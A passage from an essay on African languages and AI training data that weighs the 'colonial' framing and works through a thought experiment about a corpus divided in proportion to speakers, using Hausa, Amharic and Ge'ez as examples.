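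Táíwò does not deny that colonial rule changed how Africans use language. When he was at school in Ibadan, students from Cotonou, in today's Benin, visited for a week. The Nigerians practised their French and the visitors their English. They discovered only on the last evening that nearly all of them were Yoruba. If those students wrote online today, some would probably write in French and others in English, a division that is hard to explain without the border between British and French territory.

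Critics of the technology companies worry about African agency too. The Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola told The Republic (2025) that people too often think of technology as something that acts on Africa, as if Africans had no part in it. Harris worries that describing AI as a colonial monster may discourage scholars of African literature from helping to change what models learn. Neither thinks the companies' conduct is acceptable. The word "colonial" is more useful for identifying a particular link to colonialism, such as the advice about Nambya, than as a general name for having too little data.

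### A corpus in proportion to speakers

Suppose a developer divided the training text among languages in proportion to their number of first-language speakers. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size Meta used for Llama 3, would provide roughly 1,900 tokens per person, or a few pages. Hausa, with about 80 million speakers, would get 150 billion tokens, eight times as many as the whole AfirkaLLM collection, which covers 256 languages. A language with 10,000 speakers would get about 19 million.

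Far too little text exists to build a large corpus in which each language's share matches its share of speakers. The developer could keep the proportions by shrinking the corpus, but FineWeb2 has only about four words for each speaker of Amharic. Four words for everyone on Earth would be about 32 billion words, or roughly 0.3% of Llama 3's training text, and a model trained on so little would be poor in every language. So suppose that people wrote all the missing text, and that the corpus still contained only writing.

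The language effect would shrink greatly, and a Hausa speaker could expect much better medical advice. The knowledge effect would depend on who wrote the new text and what they wrote. If the writers mostly translated English web pages, the model would learn to discuss the subjects of those pages, such as London, in Hausa. If teachers wrote down their clans' histories, it might learn a great deal about precolonial Africa. But it would learn little of what elders had never told anyone who could write, and nothing about the epic at Kela except outsiders' guesses.

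It would also be strange to choose historical sources by how many living speakers their language has. Ge'ez, the language of the chronicles about Amda Sion, survives mainly in church services and is nobody's first language, so by that measure it would have no share of the corpus.

An opinion piece in Daily Maverick (2024), a South African newspaper, calls it superficial to think that excluded people simply need adequate representation in training data. The proportional corpus partly supports this criticism. Newton could have accepted every page in that corpus and still concluded that most African societies had no history before Europeans came, because few of the pages would date from that time. A developer could instead keep today's language shares and add English translations of several thousand recorded traditions. That corpus would depart much further from Newton's rule, but a Yoruba speaker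 who asked about those traditions in Yoruba might still get a worse answer than someone who asked in English.
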